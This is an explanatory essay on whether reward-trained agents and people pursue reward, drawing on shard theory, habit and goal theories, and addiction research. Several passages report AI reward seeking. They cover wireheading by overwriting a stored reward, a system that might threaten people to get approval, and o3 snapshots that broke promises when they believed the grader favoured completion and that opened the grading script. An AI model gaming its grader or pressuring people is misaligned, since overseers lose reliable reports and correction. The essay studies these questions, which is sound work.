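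Suppose an agent has always received a reward of 1 for each raspberry and has come to want raspberries. It then finds out that a maze contains a blueberry that gives a reward of 100. Defenders of Turner's view expect a sufficiently reflective agent to stay out of the maze, because eating the blueberry would make it want blueberries and it would then collect fewer raspberries. Critics find it bizarre that the agent can foresee what the reward will do to its desires and yet gives the reward itself no weight. One of them bets that EfficientZero, a learning program that plans, would go for the blueberry.

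Both predictions could be right, but about different planners. A planner that adds up the reward it predicts will go into the maze, while one that relies on value estimates from its own past may stay out, even if it knows that the blueberry would bring a reward of 100. The second is like the planner who refuses the electrode.

Programs like EfficientZero use both methods and correct their value estimates using the rewards they predict, so they should eventually come to value the blueberry. It is unclear whether human brains make the same correction from knowledge alone. If they do, reading an accurate description of fentanyl's effects should be enough to make some people want it, a possibility Turner's argument doesn't rule out.

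### Wireheading without wanting reward

Some people agree with Turner that agents don't aim at reward but still think wireheading is likely in some circumstances. They point out that whatever computes an agent's reward is part of the world. In a computer, the reward might be a number stored in memory. An agent could get a large number by doing its task, rewriting the rule that calculates the reward, or overwriting the stored number. All three bring high reward, so training could favour any of them.

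An agent that overwrites the number doesn't have to want reward as such. It might want a large number in that part of the memory, just as another agent wants the rubbish in the bin. It could go on wanting this after someone had disconnected that part of the memory from the learning process. It is hard to say what "wanting reward" would mean here, since several physical things could count as the reward. So whether an agent wireheads depends less on whether it wants reward than on how powerful the learning process is, how easy wireheading is, and which habits the agent learns most readily.

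On this account, the human reward circuitry is a fairly simple process that trains the rest of the brain. A person who knows about electrodes can avoid them, but the reward circuitry can't respond to an electrode until someone switches it on. The circuitry then quickly trains the person to want more. Addiction happens in the same way when someone fails to foresee what a drug will do to them. They needn't have cared about reward beforehand, and might have taken their first doses for pain.

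If this is right, users and abstainers may value reward equally but differ in what they foresaw or in whether anyone gave them the drug. It would also mean that wanting ordinary things protects people from addiction only while they avoid the first few doses.

Turner's defenders reply that even a very powerful learning process can strengthen only what an agent has done, so the agent's existing desires still control what it learns next. Critics answer that reward circuitry might do a little planning of its own and nudge people towards addictive things before they recognise the danger. Neither side offers evidence that human reward circuitry does this.

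### Whether brains are reward learners at all

Turner uses people as evidence about what reward learning produces. That works only if reward learning produced most of what people want, and some critics doubt that it did. People want their children to do well and are afraid of dying, and it isn't obvious how they could have learned either from reward, especially the fear of death, since nobody can die and then learn from it. If evolution built much of human motivation in some other way, the fact that people don't chase reward is only weak evidence about reward learners in general.

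Defenders reply that a reward learner can have other parts. A planning program of this kind also contains a model of the world that learns by prediction, and engineers still call it a reinforcement learning agent. Genes fix how the brainstem regulates the heartbeat, but that has little to do with what a person wants in life. On this view, the reward function's unusually large influence on people's goals is enough to make them reward learners.

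Pope makes the stronger claim that reward signals and the reduction of prediction errors account for most human learning. His main evidence is that brains resemble modern AI systems, which learn mostly by predicting data and then receive a smaller amount of reward training. This resemblance makes his claim more plausible, but two systems can learn in similar ways without getting their desires from the same source. The salt-deprived rats are a clear example of the kind of desire the critics mean.

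The objection mainly makes people weaker evidence of what reward learners are like. It doesn't show that people pursue reward. If anything, it is another reason to think they don't, since a desire that never came from reward is even less likely to track it.

### Desires that fit reward too closely or too loosely

Byrnes treats the question as a matter of degree. He thinks people have two learning processes that run all the time, one that updates beliefs and one that updates desires. Being told that Kampala is the capital of Uganda changes what a person believes but not what they want. If they try a new activity and find it very pleasant, they will want to do it again, and if they become depressed, they may lose the desire for things they used to enjoy.

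Together these processes bring desires closer and closer to the reward function. With enough experience and nothing to interrupt the processes, the learner would become a reward maximiser. Turner describes a learner whose desires have stopped well short of that point, and the planning theorists describe one whose desires have come much nearer to it. Both kinds of learner are possible, so the disagreement about people is over how far these processes usually go and what limits them.

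Deliberate avoidance can limit this learning, and Byrnes hypothesises that the brain also pauses some of it automatically. In his account of compassion, the brain learns to recognise other people's feelings when they are physically present. When they are absent, compassion can still arise, but the learning stops. That would explain why most people don't gradually learn to cheat absent friends, even though they would often get away with it. Phobias may work in a similar way. If the idea of a spider is enough to cause alarm, seeing thousands of harmless spiders may fail to correct the reaction.

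He sees two dangers in building AI and offers no solution to either. If desires fit the reward function too closely, the agent will exploit the function's flaws. A system rewarded for positive human feedback might threaten people until they give it, and wireheading is a special case of this problem. If desires fit too loosely, they depend on accidents such as which experiences came first. They may also rest on vague ideas, like "human flourishing", that have odd implications in new situations.

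The loose fit between reward and desire also makes human choices hard to predict. Someone who knew a maximiser's reward function, prospects and discount factor could roughly predict its choices. Predicting the choices of a person whose desires stopped updating early would also require knowing what happened to them, and in what order.

Byrnes thinks that agents with foresight will usually protect their desires. A man halfway through a long campaign for nuclear disarmament would refuse a drug that left him blissfully content with the world as it is, because his campaign would then fail. But people don't always do so. Some radical teenagers tell their friends to shoot them if they ever become conservative, yet many older people are glad that their desires have changed. People also often seek out parenthood and religious conversion, which can change what they want at least as much as some drugs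 do. So a general wish to keep one's present desires can't be the whole reason most people refuse heroin.

### From people to AI systems

People who work on AI alignment care about this because they want AI systems to have the goals their makers intend, and humans are their only example of a general intelligence that learned partly from reward. Pope thinks the best way to give AI human values is to copy, as far as possible, the process that formed them in people. He compares this with copying a painting. A photograph captures the colours better than a painter could, but it misses the texture of the brushwork and the smell of the paint. A painted copy reproduces some of these qualities without anyone having to list them.

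The simplest argument from people to AI is that reward trained people, most people don't pursue reward above everything else, and so AI systems trained by reward probably won't either. Its weak point is that people have a particular reward function. *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (Byrnes, 2025) argues that much of people's reward comes from others' approval, real or imagined, and that AI systems which learn purely from reward will lack this drive unless programmers build it in, which nobody yet knows how to do.

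Byrnes illustrates this with a robot whose owner secretly presses a reward button when they notice that it has followed the rules. He expects the robot to learn to want its owner to notice it following the rules, but not to take pride, as most people do, in following them when nobody is looking. Turner could be right about how reward forms desires, and the robot's desires could still be nothing like a person's.

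Byrnes is also unsatisfied with shard theory's explanation of why people aren't ruthless. In his view, people mostly endorse the desires that would impress their friends and idols, so they have no particular reason to keep the desires they have now. This suggests a different explanation for why somebody refuses heroin but welcomes parenthood, which is that the people they admire have children and don't use heroin.

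Language models complicate the comparison, because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing before any training by reward. Byrnes accepts that they copy some of the behaviour that comes from people's need for approval, but he doesn't know whether this will last as they become more capable.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence of reward seeking in these models. The researchers studied snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They trained copies of each snapshot on invented documents about the grader, the automated process that scores the model's work. Some copies learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and others learned the reverse. The copies then faced a coding task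 that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. Copies of a late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time if they had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% if they had learned that it rewards honesty. For an earlier snapshot the figures were 40% and 24%, so more training seems to have made the model more sensitive to what it believed the grader rewarded. The researchers limit their claims to the tasks they tested, and their method can't distinguish a model that wants the grader's approval for its own sake from one that wants it as a means to something else.

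The result fits critics' objection to Turner's essay that a grader's judgement nearly always differs a little from the task it is supposed to measure. An agent that thinks about the grader will therefore do slightly better on many tasks, they argued, and training will strengthen that way of thinking. Turner allowed that reward could become an agent's target and noted that training on many tasks might encourage this. But the result makes it harder to treat reward seeking as an unlikely outcome of training by reward.

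The behaviour of o3 is weaker evidence about people. A language model can read about graders before its reward training begins, and Højmark and colleagues report that some snapshots of o3 searched for the grading script and opened it. For most of history, nobody knew that the brain had reward circuits, so people had few thoughts about reward for those circuits to strengthen. If that is why people differ from o3, people who habitually think about their choices in terms of dopamine should be somewhat more willing than others to accept an electrode that stimulates their reward circuits.

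## The case that goals and habits need no reward signal

Turner denies that people mainly pursue reward, but he still uses reward to explain how they acquired their desires. Other theories give reward a smaller role. Some researchers think people value things by how close those things bring them to a goal, or that actions become habits through repetition alone. Others doubt that the brain usually assigns values to options at all, or replace reward with a different quantity.

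### Value as distance to a goal

A game-playing program receives its score as a number. Juechems and Summerfield (2019), in *Where does value come from?*, point out that nothing in nature gives an animal such a number. An animal senses the taste of an apple as it senses anything else, and has to work out what the taste is worth. Genes can determine how hunger and fatigue change that value. But a hamburger is also worth less to someone who is nervous before an exam, or to a committed vegetarian, and it is hard to see how genes could determine that in advance.

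Their answer extends an old theory of bodily needs. The body has a setpoint for water, meaning a target level, and a drink is valuable because it closes the gap. Juechems and Summerfield suggest that people form further setpoints as they learn, for things like financial stability or moral worth. An act is then worth the distance it closes:

value = D(before) − D(after)

D is the straight-line distance between a person's present state and their setpoints across all their goals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone is 3 units short of the money they want and 3 units short of the company they want. D is then √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2. A job that brings 2 units of money cuts it to √(1² + 3²), about 3.2. A job that brings 1 unit of each cuts it to √(2² + 2²), about 2.8, so they prefer the second job. If they already had all the company they wanted, they would prefer the first.

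The value of a thing can therefore change without new learning. Animals approach food faster when they are hungry, and their speed adjusts at once, whatever their training. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* describes a similar effect in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, where cells respond less to a smell that signals a juice once the animal has drunk its fill of that juice. The salt-deprived rats are another example, since the sprayer became attractive as soon as they needed salt.

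The evidence for goals outside the body is less direct. People work hard to solve a puzzle or climb a mountain when finishing seems to be the only reward, and they sometimes finish projects that they know will lose money. *Building momentum* adds a rule for switching between goals, in which steady progress strengthens the drive to continue and a slump pushes the person towards a more attainable goal.

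On this account, a climber who wants to climb a cliff without a rope gets little closer to that goal by climbing it with one. A couple with a setpoint of two children stop at two, while a couple with a setpoint of eight still want another after seven. But nobody is born wanting eight children, and unless something limits which setpoints people can form, the theory can fit any choice, just as reward maximisation can if the reward function is chosen freely.

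### Habits that grow by repetition

The psychologist Edward Thorndike is famous for the law of effect, which states that people repeat acts that turned out well. He also proposed a law of exercise, which states that people tend to repeat what they have done before, regardless of reward (*Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task*). In *Habits without Values*, Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019) built a computational model of habit on the law of exercise. In their model, taking an action directly strengthens the habit of taking it, whatever the outcome.

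Suppose habit strength runs from 0 to 1 and each visit to the bakery closes a tenth of the remaining gap. After twenty-two visits, the strength is about 0.9. The value estimate in the earlier example grew along the same curve, so habit learning and reward learning look alike as long as the pastry is good. But if the pastry had been worthless from the start, the value estimate would have stayed at 0, while the habit would still have reached 0.9 if something kept bringing the person back. And if the recipe gets worse, the value estimate falls with every visit, but the habit keeps growing.

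The Brown Daily Herald's *Study suggests habits formed by repetition not reward* (2019) draws a similar contrast between repetition and reward. If habits depended on value, relearning what an outcome is worth should be enough to change them. The article also reports that the researchers tested their model in computer simulations, not on living creatures.

In *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024) varied how often people made a response separately from how much it was worth. The more often people had made a choice in training, the stronger the habit was afterwards, and this effect had little to do with value-based measures of habit. A learner driven only by reward shouldn't show this effect. Schonberg and Katz (2020), in *A Neural Pathway for Nonreinforced Preference Change*, argue that preferences can also change without external reinforcement, probably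 through attention.

An outcome's value may still limit habits. Eder and Dignath (2019), in *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, reviewed experiments in which a cue associated with an outcome prompts the action that used to produce it. Letting people eat their fill of a food did not weaken the cue's effect, but making the outcome completely worthless disrupted it substantially.

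Repetition also can't explain a first cigarette, because something else has to prompt it. It better explains why smokers continue. *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* (Melnikoff, Bargh and Wood, 2021) cites figures showing that about 70% of smokers say they want to quit and fewer than one in ten succeed each year, though withdrawal could produce the same figures. A climber who has rehearsed a route many times on a rope may perform the moves with little thought. But they will also have tied in every time, so repetition doesn't explain why they would climb without a rope.

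### Whether the brain computes value

Even if people compare distances to their goals, the brain still has to put a number on each option. Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, doubt that it usually does. They define value as the worth of a single item on one scale that covers food, money, leisure and everything else. This corresponds to the reward r in the earlier formulas, not the value estimate V.

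People don't need such a scale to choose between an orange and a car. A thirsty person takes the orange, and a person who has to get somewhere takes the car. For closer choices, people may use a shortcut like the priority heuristic, comparing the options on one feature and moving to the next only if the first doesn't decide it.

Suppose someone is choosing between three jobs. Job A pays 30,000 and has a ten-minute commute, job B pays 32,000 with a twenty-minute commute, and job C pays 34,000 with a thirty-minute commute. The person picks the higher pay if the difference is at least 3,000, and otherwise the shorter commute. They will choose A over B and B over C, but C over A. Like the earlier circle of tea, coffee and juice, these choices don't fit a single scale, but one rule explains all three. Schultz's monkeys didn't choose in circles, but Hayden and Niv note that the priority heuristic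 explains several circular patterns of choice and other puzzles about how people treat risk.

One such puzzle is a game in which a player tosses a coin until it lands heads. They win 1 dollar if that happens on the first toss, 2 dollars on the second, 4 on the third, and so on. Each possible ending adds 50 cents to the expected winnings, so the total is infinite, yet people won't pay even 10 dollars to play. The traditional explanation is that each extra dollar matters less than the one before. But to explain this game, the value of extra money has to fall so fast that it no longer fits people's other choices. Hayden and Niv report that mental shortcuts fit people's choices in the game better.

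Brain recordings seem to support the opposite view. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, which questions whether people have a common scale of value, describes the evidence usually cited for one. The same brain regions respond to money, pleasant smells and attractive faces, and part of one region tracks the rate at which people trade money for seeing such faces. Hayden and Niv reply that this activity might reflect attention or preparation to act, which also rise with value.

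Experiments that interfere with the brain are more informative, but their results conflict. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* cites work in which electrical stimulation of the orbitofrontal cortex showed a causal link between the values encoded there and choices. *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* reports that switching off the inner part made no difference to choices. Research summarised in NIDA's *Hot Off the Press* (2020) found that animals needed the outer part for new economic choices but not for established ones. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* notes that several other regions also represent value, so switching off one region may not remove the signal.

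These results fit a moderate version of Hayden and Niv's view, in which the brain computes values when a choice is unfamiliar but usually chooses without them. A couple thinking about a third child might decide based on the mother's health, without ever weighing the joys of another child against the drawbacks.

Hayden and Niv propose instead that people learn directly which acts to choose. The REINFORCE algorithm works this way, but it still needs reward to determine which acts to strengthen. So even if Hayden and Niv are right that people rarely compute economic value, people may still learn from reward.

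### Keeping many futures open

In *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022) go further and drop the pursuit of food, money or survival as a basic aim. They propose the maximum occupancy principle, that agents act to keep doing as many different things as possible. Under this principle, an agent eats because it couldn't do anything if it starved.

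They measure variety by entropy, H = −Σ p ln p, where p is the probability that the agent takes each available act. If it always takes the same act, H is 0. With two equally likely acts H is 0.69, and with four it is 1.39. In the simplest version, the agent maximises

H₀ + γH₁ + γ²H₂ + …

with γ as the discount factor. A dead agent has only one thing it can do, for ever, so every later term is 0. The agent therefore avoids death although nobody rewards it for surviving.

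In one simulation, an agent lived in four rooms with food in a corner of each. Every step used energy. The occupancy agent built up its reserves and explored all four rooms, but when its energy ran low it went almost straight to the food. An agent rewarded for food spent most of its time beside one food source, and an agent that moved at random soon died.

In another simulation, a mouse shared its space with a cat that chased it. The mouse often teased the cat and led it round an obstacle, which left the food unguarded. It went clockwise and anticlockwise about equally often, whereas a mouse given a reward of 1 for each step it survived went clockwise 90% of the time. The researchers also simulated a four-legged robot, which learned to walk, jump and spin without any reward for it.

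*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) extended the principle to agents that can't observe everything around them. These agents also switched between seeking food and exploring, depending on their energy and beliefs.

The simulations show that purposeful behaviour can come from a drive for variety, but they don't show that people have one. The theory can explain some risk-taking. With γ at 0.9, a safe life with four equally likely acts at every step scores about 13.9. A life with eight scores higher if the chance of dying at each step is below about 5.6%, so an agent might give up some safety for a wider choice of acts. But the theory should favour climbing with a rope, because a climber who can survive a fall can try more moves. The theory also fits addiction poorly, because addiction tends to narrow what a person can do later.

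A couple might stay childless to keep more futures open, but to explain a family of eight, the theory would probably have to count the children's freedom too. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tried something similar with an agent that could open or close a fence around a pet. The agent left the fence open about half the time when they gave no weight to how unpredictable its surroundings were, and almost always when they gave this as much weight as the variety of the agent's own acts. They call this a basic form of altruism, but the agent gained from the pet's unpredictable movements, not its welfare.

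### Values as concepts learned from other people

None of these mechanisms explains very well why someone would want to be a good mother or an honest person. Some people who work on AI alignment argue that such values are mainly concepts, largely verbal, that people learn from their culture.

Like Pope, defenders of this view think the brain learns largely by prediction. Much of what people hear and read is about how to behave, so the brain's model of the world comes to include concepts like loyalty and justice, and a good idea of which acts others will praise. Someone who is cold or hungry acts mostly on basic drives. Once satisfied, those drives leave much undecided, so the person plans by asking what they should do, and gets most of the answer from their culture.

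Concepts become attractive partly by association. Someone who admires freedom and keeps hearing people talk about free soloing in terms of freedom may come to admire free soloing somewhat too. This would explain why people's opinions on logically unrelated political questions tend to go together, and why a book can change what someone values. A woman whose community thinks of a good mother as one with many children may want eight, while her cousin in another city wants none.

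Reward still plays a role in this account. Praise helps teach people which concepts to care about, and the brain uses a learned prediction of reward to rate plans that involve them. The distinctive claim is that these values can then guide people independently of their innate drives. Critics answer that the drive for social status is as basic as hunger and persists even when people are warm and fed. Defenders accept that status is rewarding but point out that people gain it in different ways in different cultures. They also admit that much of their neuroscience is speculative.

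### When a goal is a reward by another name

Reward theorists can reply that reaching a goal and having many options are both rewards in themselves. *What's the Goal?* defines a goal's value as the reward or utility a person expects from pursuing or reaching it. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) writes the occupancy principle as a reward function, and Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues themselves call occupancy an intrinsic reward.

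In some cases, the difference between pursuing a goal and maximising reward is only one of notation. Suppose an agent's reward at each step is how much closer it gets to its goal. If it starts 4 units away and moves to 3, then 1, then 0, its rewards are 1, 2 and 1, which add up to 4. The rewards on every other route to the goal also add up to 4, and on any route that stops short they add up to less. So without discounting, maximising total reward is the same as ending as close to the goal as possible.

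Juechems and Summerfield accept this equivalence for a thirsty animal that works for water. The equivalence breaks down as the animal drinks its fill, but the researcher has usually ended the experiment by then. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove another equivalence for the free energy principle, a theory in which agents try to stay in the states they prefer. In a world without chance, and with future rewards discounted, such an agent behaves like one that gets a reward of 1 for every step it is alive and 0 once it is dead.

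The theories can be tested against each other when each side says in advance what counts as a reward or a goal. If the reward from water depends only on the amount, an animal that has drunk its fill should keep working for more, whereas the setpoint theory predicts that it will stop. A reward theorist can let the reward depend on thirst, and then both theories predict that the animal will stop. That change is reasonable because researchers can control how much an animal has drunk. But citing a climber's goal doesn't explain the climb if the climb is the only evidence for the goal.

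Someone could also defend a reward-based explanation of habits by assuming that repeating an action is itself slightly rewarding. Hayden and Niv warn that such moves risk circularity, because if value can depend on whatever a person has just done, it explains no more than a record of their recent choices would. If reward means only what a person receives for a response, experiments like the one by Nebe and colleagues can distinguish the effects of repetition from those of reward.

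Unlike an ordinary reward function, the occupancy principle bases the reward for an act on how likely the agent was to take it, so a less likely act earns more. An occupancy agent therefore keeps varying what it does even when it has nothing left to learn about its surroundings, whereas an agent with an ordinary reward function can then settle on one best way of behaving.

*Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning* shows how to test the idea that reaching a goal is itself rewarding. When people learn which options pay best, they often judge an outcome by what else was available. One explanation is that they rescale each outcome to the range on offer. A rival model adds to the payoff an internal reward that depends on whether the outcome met the person's goal. This model explained three earlier data sets, with 935 participants, as well as rescaling did.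 It then did better than rescaling in a new preregistered experiment, and the result held up in an independent sample. Reaching a goal therefore seems to work as a reward, at least in simple laboratory choices.

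## Who becomes addicted to opioids and who does not

Opioids such as morphine, heroin and fentanyl can produce an intense reward, so they are a good test of whether people pursue reward above everything else. If most people who have felt that reward go back to their jobs and families, then either something outweighs it or they weren't pursuing reward.

### What overdose deaths measure

Fentanyl is up to 50 times as potent as heroin, according to El Colombiano's *Muertes por sobredosis de fentanilo cayeron 34 % en Estados Unidos*. Potency measures how little of a drug produces a given effect, so a dose of fentanyl needn't be 50 times as rewarding as a dose of heroin. But potency helps explain overdose deaths, because at that ratio, if a dealer accidentally puts an extra milligram of fentanyl into a pill, it has as much effect as an extra 50 milligrams of heroin.

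An estimated 69,973 people in the United States died of drug overdoses in 2025, almost 14% fewer than in 2024, according to the CDC's *U.S. Overdose Deaths Decrease for Third Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026). Of those deaths, 44,564 involved opioids. Newser's *Overdose Deaths Dropped 14% Last Year* (2026) reports 38,084 deaths involving synthetic opioids, mostly fentanyl, or roughly one American in 9,000. The CDC later estimated 67,798 overdose deaths for the twelve months to March 2026. These counts are provisional.

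Overdose deaths are a poor guide to choice, because they depend on how likely each dose is to kill as well as on how many people take the drug. Naloxone, a medicine that reverses opioid overdoses, can cut deaths without anyone choosing differently. WGCU's *As overdose deaths fall, White House makes misleading claims* (2026) reports that deaths have fallen for at least 39 months in a row, and had already dropped by about a third when President Biden left office in January 2025. Drug policy researchers attribute the fall partly to naloxone, wider access to healthcare and a deal with China that disrupted the supply of chemicals for making fentanyl, though they don't yet fully understand the causes. Innate drives can't have changed that much in two years. In 2025, deaths also fell by at least a quarter in Vermont while rising by at least a tenth in Colorado, and reward functions in the two states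 are unlikely to have moved in opposite directions.

Some of the people who died of fentanyl hadn't chosen to take it, since heroin, cocaine and counterfeit pills may have fentanyl mixed in. Newer opioids reach people the same way. PBS's *U.S. overdose deaths fell again in 2025* (2026) describes one, cychlorphine, which may be ten times as strong as fentanyl and which dealers add to other drugs without telling the buyer. CDC's *About Overdose Prevention* reports that deaths involving more than one drug have increased, but a mixture in the blood doesn't show which drugs the person meant to take.

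If a man dies from fentanyl in what he thought was cocaine, a theory of choice has to explain why he bought cocaine. He may have been maximising expected reward while mistaken about the risk, like Cara in the earlier example. If he survives, the fentanyl can still change what he wants. On Turner's account, he might come to want that dealer's cocaine without ever having wanted fentanyl.

### How many users become dependent

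Surveys of users tell us more about choice than death counts do. In *Comparative Epidemiology of Dependence on Tobacco, Alcohol, Controlled Substances, and Inhalants*, Anthony, Warner and Kessler (1994) analysed a 1990–1992 survey of 8,098 Americans aged 15 to 54. They counted as dependent anyone who had shown at least three of nine signs, such as withdrawal symptoms, failed attempts to cut down, or continued use despite knowing it was causing problems. The signs had to persist for a month or recur over a longer period.

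About a third of smokers had been dependent on tobacco at some time in their lives, compared with about 15% of drinkers. The figure was also about 15% for people who had used an inhalant, an illegal drug, or a controlled medicine without a doctor's approval. In the whole population, 7.5% had been dependent on one of these other drugs. Together, these last two figures imply that out of every 200 people, about 100 had never tried any of these other drugs, 85 had tried one without becoming dependent, and 15 had become dependent.

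The 15% figure combines heroin with cannabis, so it isn't an estimate for opioids. The survey also left out people living in institutions, which would include prisons, and anyone who had already died of an overdose. Anthony and colleagues acknowledge that people have many reasons to deny using illegal drugs. Still, the 15% would become a majority only if the survey had missed a very large number of cases of addiction.

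A later study estimated how the risk builds up after first use. Lopez-Quintero, Pérez de los Cobos and colleagues (2010), in *Probability and predictors of transition from first use to dependence*, used another large American survey. Drug Policy Facts quotes their main estimates:

| Drug | Dependent within ten years of first use | Dependent at some time in life |
|---|---|---|
| Nicotine | 15.6% | 67.5% |
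| Alcohol | 11.0% | 22.7% |
| Cocaine | 14.8% | 20.9% |
| Cannabis | 5.9% | 8.9% |

The lifetime figure for nicotine is about twice the share that Anthony and colleagues found for tobacco. This is probably partly because they counted only people who had become dependent by the time of the interview, and counted anyone who had ever smoked even one cigarette as a smoker.

Nicotine and cocaine carry almost the same risk of dependence in the first ten years of use. Most cocaine users who become dependent do so within that time, while most nicotine users who become dependent do so later. Over a lifetime, the share of users who become dependent is more than three times as large for nicotine as for cocaine. This counts against the idea that the most intense rewards make the most people dependent, since few people would describe a cigarette as more intense than cocaine.

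A reward maximiser could still find smoking harder to refuse, because cigarettes were legal and fairly cheap for most of the period these surveys cover, and their worst effects come decades later. On the habit theory, smoking is harder to refuse because smokers repeat it so often. Someone who smokes twenty cigarettes a day does so about 7,300 times a year, far more often than most cocaine users take the drug. Comparing drugs can't show which explanation is right, because cigarettes differ from cocaine in price and legality as well as frequency of use.

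### Soldiers who used heroin in Vietnam

The best-known evidence on opioids comes from Lee Robins' study of American soldiers who served in Vietnam. In 1971, two congressmen returned from Vietnam claiming that 10–15% of servicemen there were addicted to heroin. In response, President Nixon's new drug adviser, Jerome Jaffe, had the military test soldiers' urine before they flew home. Anyone who tested positive had to stay for about two weeks to get the drug out of their system. Jaffe also commissioned Robins, who had studied drug use and antisocial behaviour in young Americans, to find out what happened to the men afterwards (Hall and Weier, 2016, *Lee Robins' studies of heroin use among US Vietnam veterans*).

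Robins and her colleagues took a random sample of 450 enlisted men who came home in September 1971, and another 450 who had tested positive that month for opiates (opioids that come from the opium poppy, including heroin). They interviewed 95% of the men 8 to 12 months after their return. Army records and fresh urine samples generally matched what the men said about their drug use.

In the random sample, 43% had used opiates in Vietnam, and 34% had used heroin. About 20% had used enough to suffer withdrawal symptoms for two days or more. After they came home, 10% used heroin at least once, but just under 1% became addicted again.

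The 1% is a share of all the veterans, though people often quote it as the relapse rate. If everyone who became addicted again had been among the 20% with withdrawal symptoms, the relapse rate in that group was about 5%. *Bridging the Gap between Philosophers of Mind and Brain Researchers* cites a later paper by Robins that gives the same figure. A longer follow-up found that 5% of all veterans had been addicted at some point in the three years since Vietnam, though only 2% were addicted at the end. So most of the men who had been dependent in Vietnam did not relapse, but as many as a quarter may have done so for a time.

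This is a problem for the claim that ordinary desires protect people only until they have had a few doses. These men had taken many more than that, and they mostly avoided heroin after they returned, even though most of them said it was easy to get where they lived.

Their behaviour in Vietnam doesn't fit the idea that heroin is irresistible either. The men generally took it behind the lines or on leave and avoided it in the field, so most users took it less than once a day. A model-free agent with a very high value estimate for heroin would have taken it whenever it could. The soldiers adjusted their use to the danger, which suggests that they were planning ahead, or at least had learned different habits for different places.

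Becker and Murphy's model of rational addiction also fits these men poorly. It predicts few steady light users of a strongly addictive drug, but light use was common in Vietnam. A tour of duty may have been too short for most of the men to settle into either abstinence or heavy use, since most users took heroin for less than a year.

### What changed when the soldiers came home

The soldiers came home to weaker, more expensive heroin. In Vietnam it was about 90% pure and cost around 6 dollars a day. In the United States it was less than 10% pure and cost 20 dollars a bag. Smoking heroin this weak and expensive is wasteful, and injecting gets the most out of it. But only 9% of users in Vietnam had injected, so many of the others would have had to start using needles to get the same effect.

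The men also left behind the boredom, homesickness and disturbed sleep that they gave as reasons for using heroin, along with the places and friends they associated with it. When Robins asked why they had stayed off heroin at home, they mainly mentioned strong disapproval from friends and family, and fears of addiction, illness and arrest.

An economist can explain the whole result by the rise in heroin's price and in the danger and shame of using it. A habit theorist can point out that the soldiers had left the surroundings that prompted their drug use. The role of family disapproval gives some support to the argument that people's values come largely from their culture. Robins called her study a "natural experiment", but nobody varied these factors one at a time. To separate them, researchers would have needed a group of soldiers who came home to cheap, pure heroin, or a group who stayed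 in Vietnam while the price rose.

The veterans may have feared the misery addiction brings, or they may have feared losing the desires they had. Asking whether they would have taken heroin if it were safe, free and legal, and nobody would ever find out, might have shown which they feared more.

The veterans' recovery looks less complete when alcohol is included. About one in four of the men had been heavy drinkers with symptoms before they went to Vietnam, and the share fell to one in six while they were there. The army allowed enlisted men only beer, and heavy drinkers were less likely to use heroin. Three years after their return, more than a third of the veterans had a serious problem with alcohol, especially those who had used heroin in Vietnam.

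So some of these men probably replaced one drug with another when the prices changed, as an economist would expect. This also fits the theory that reward shapes desires, if they had come to want to be drunk or high, rather than heroin specifically. It fits less well with the hopeful explanation that they gave up heroin because they had rediscovered their families and jobs. They continued to use cannabis, amphetamines and barbiturates at similar rates after they got home.

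### Rats that choose between cocaine and sweet water

Animal experiments can vary one thing at a time, but many offer the animal a drug and little else. *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats* reports that when rats could choose between cocaine and water sweetened with saccharin, most abstained from cocaine and only a few preferred it.

The researchers measured the strength of these preferences by changing how much work a reward took relative to cocaine, until the rats were indifferent between the two. To use invented numbers, if cocaine takes one lever press and a rat is indifferent once sweet water takes eight, sweet water has a score of 8. Cocaine has a score of 1 by definition. Three experiments gave similar scores for the sweetest saccharin solution, so the preference seems stable.

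Some explanations for why people abstain from drugs can't apply to these rats. They weren't avoiding cocaine for fear of arrest or their family's disapproval. They had tried both rewards, so inexperience with cocaine can't explain their choice. Saccharin contains no calories, so they weren't giving up cocaine for something that would feed them or help them raise offspring. They seem to have compared the two rewards and taken the one they liked or wanted more.

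The experiments used cocaine, however, and rats might respond differently to heroin or fentanyl. Also, if the sweetness comes even a few seconds before the drug takes effect, a rat that steeply discounts delayed rewards might choose the sweetness although the drug would bring more reward in total.

The researchers suggest that most rats are resilient and take cocaine in standard experiments only because they have nothing better to do. A minority may be vulnerable to something more like addiction. If this is right, many older experiments have exaggerated the power of drugs, because pressing the only lever in a cage doesn't show that an animal prefers the drug to other rewards.

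A common scale like this can be tested. Suppose sweet water scores 8 and sugar water 4. If the rats are maximising a single quantity, and effort affects both drinks in the same way, they should be indifferent between them when sweet water takes twice as much work to get. A large departure from that ratio would suggest that they choose by rules that depend on which two options are present, as in Hayden and Niv's priority heuristic. A ratio close to two would support the claim that rats behave as if they were maximising something, but not the claim that they aim at the reward signal.

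### Paying people to stay off drugs

The closest human equivalent is contingency management, a treatment in which a clinic gives patients money or other rewards for staying off a drug. The psychologist Stephen Higgins and his colleagues tried it with people addicted to cocaine. *Bridging the Gap* reports that their patients stayed off cocaine significantly longer than patients in a 12-step programme, the approach used by Alcoholics Anonymous. Higgins's patients also received education about drugs and their consequences, so the rewards may not account for the whole difference.

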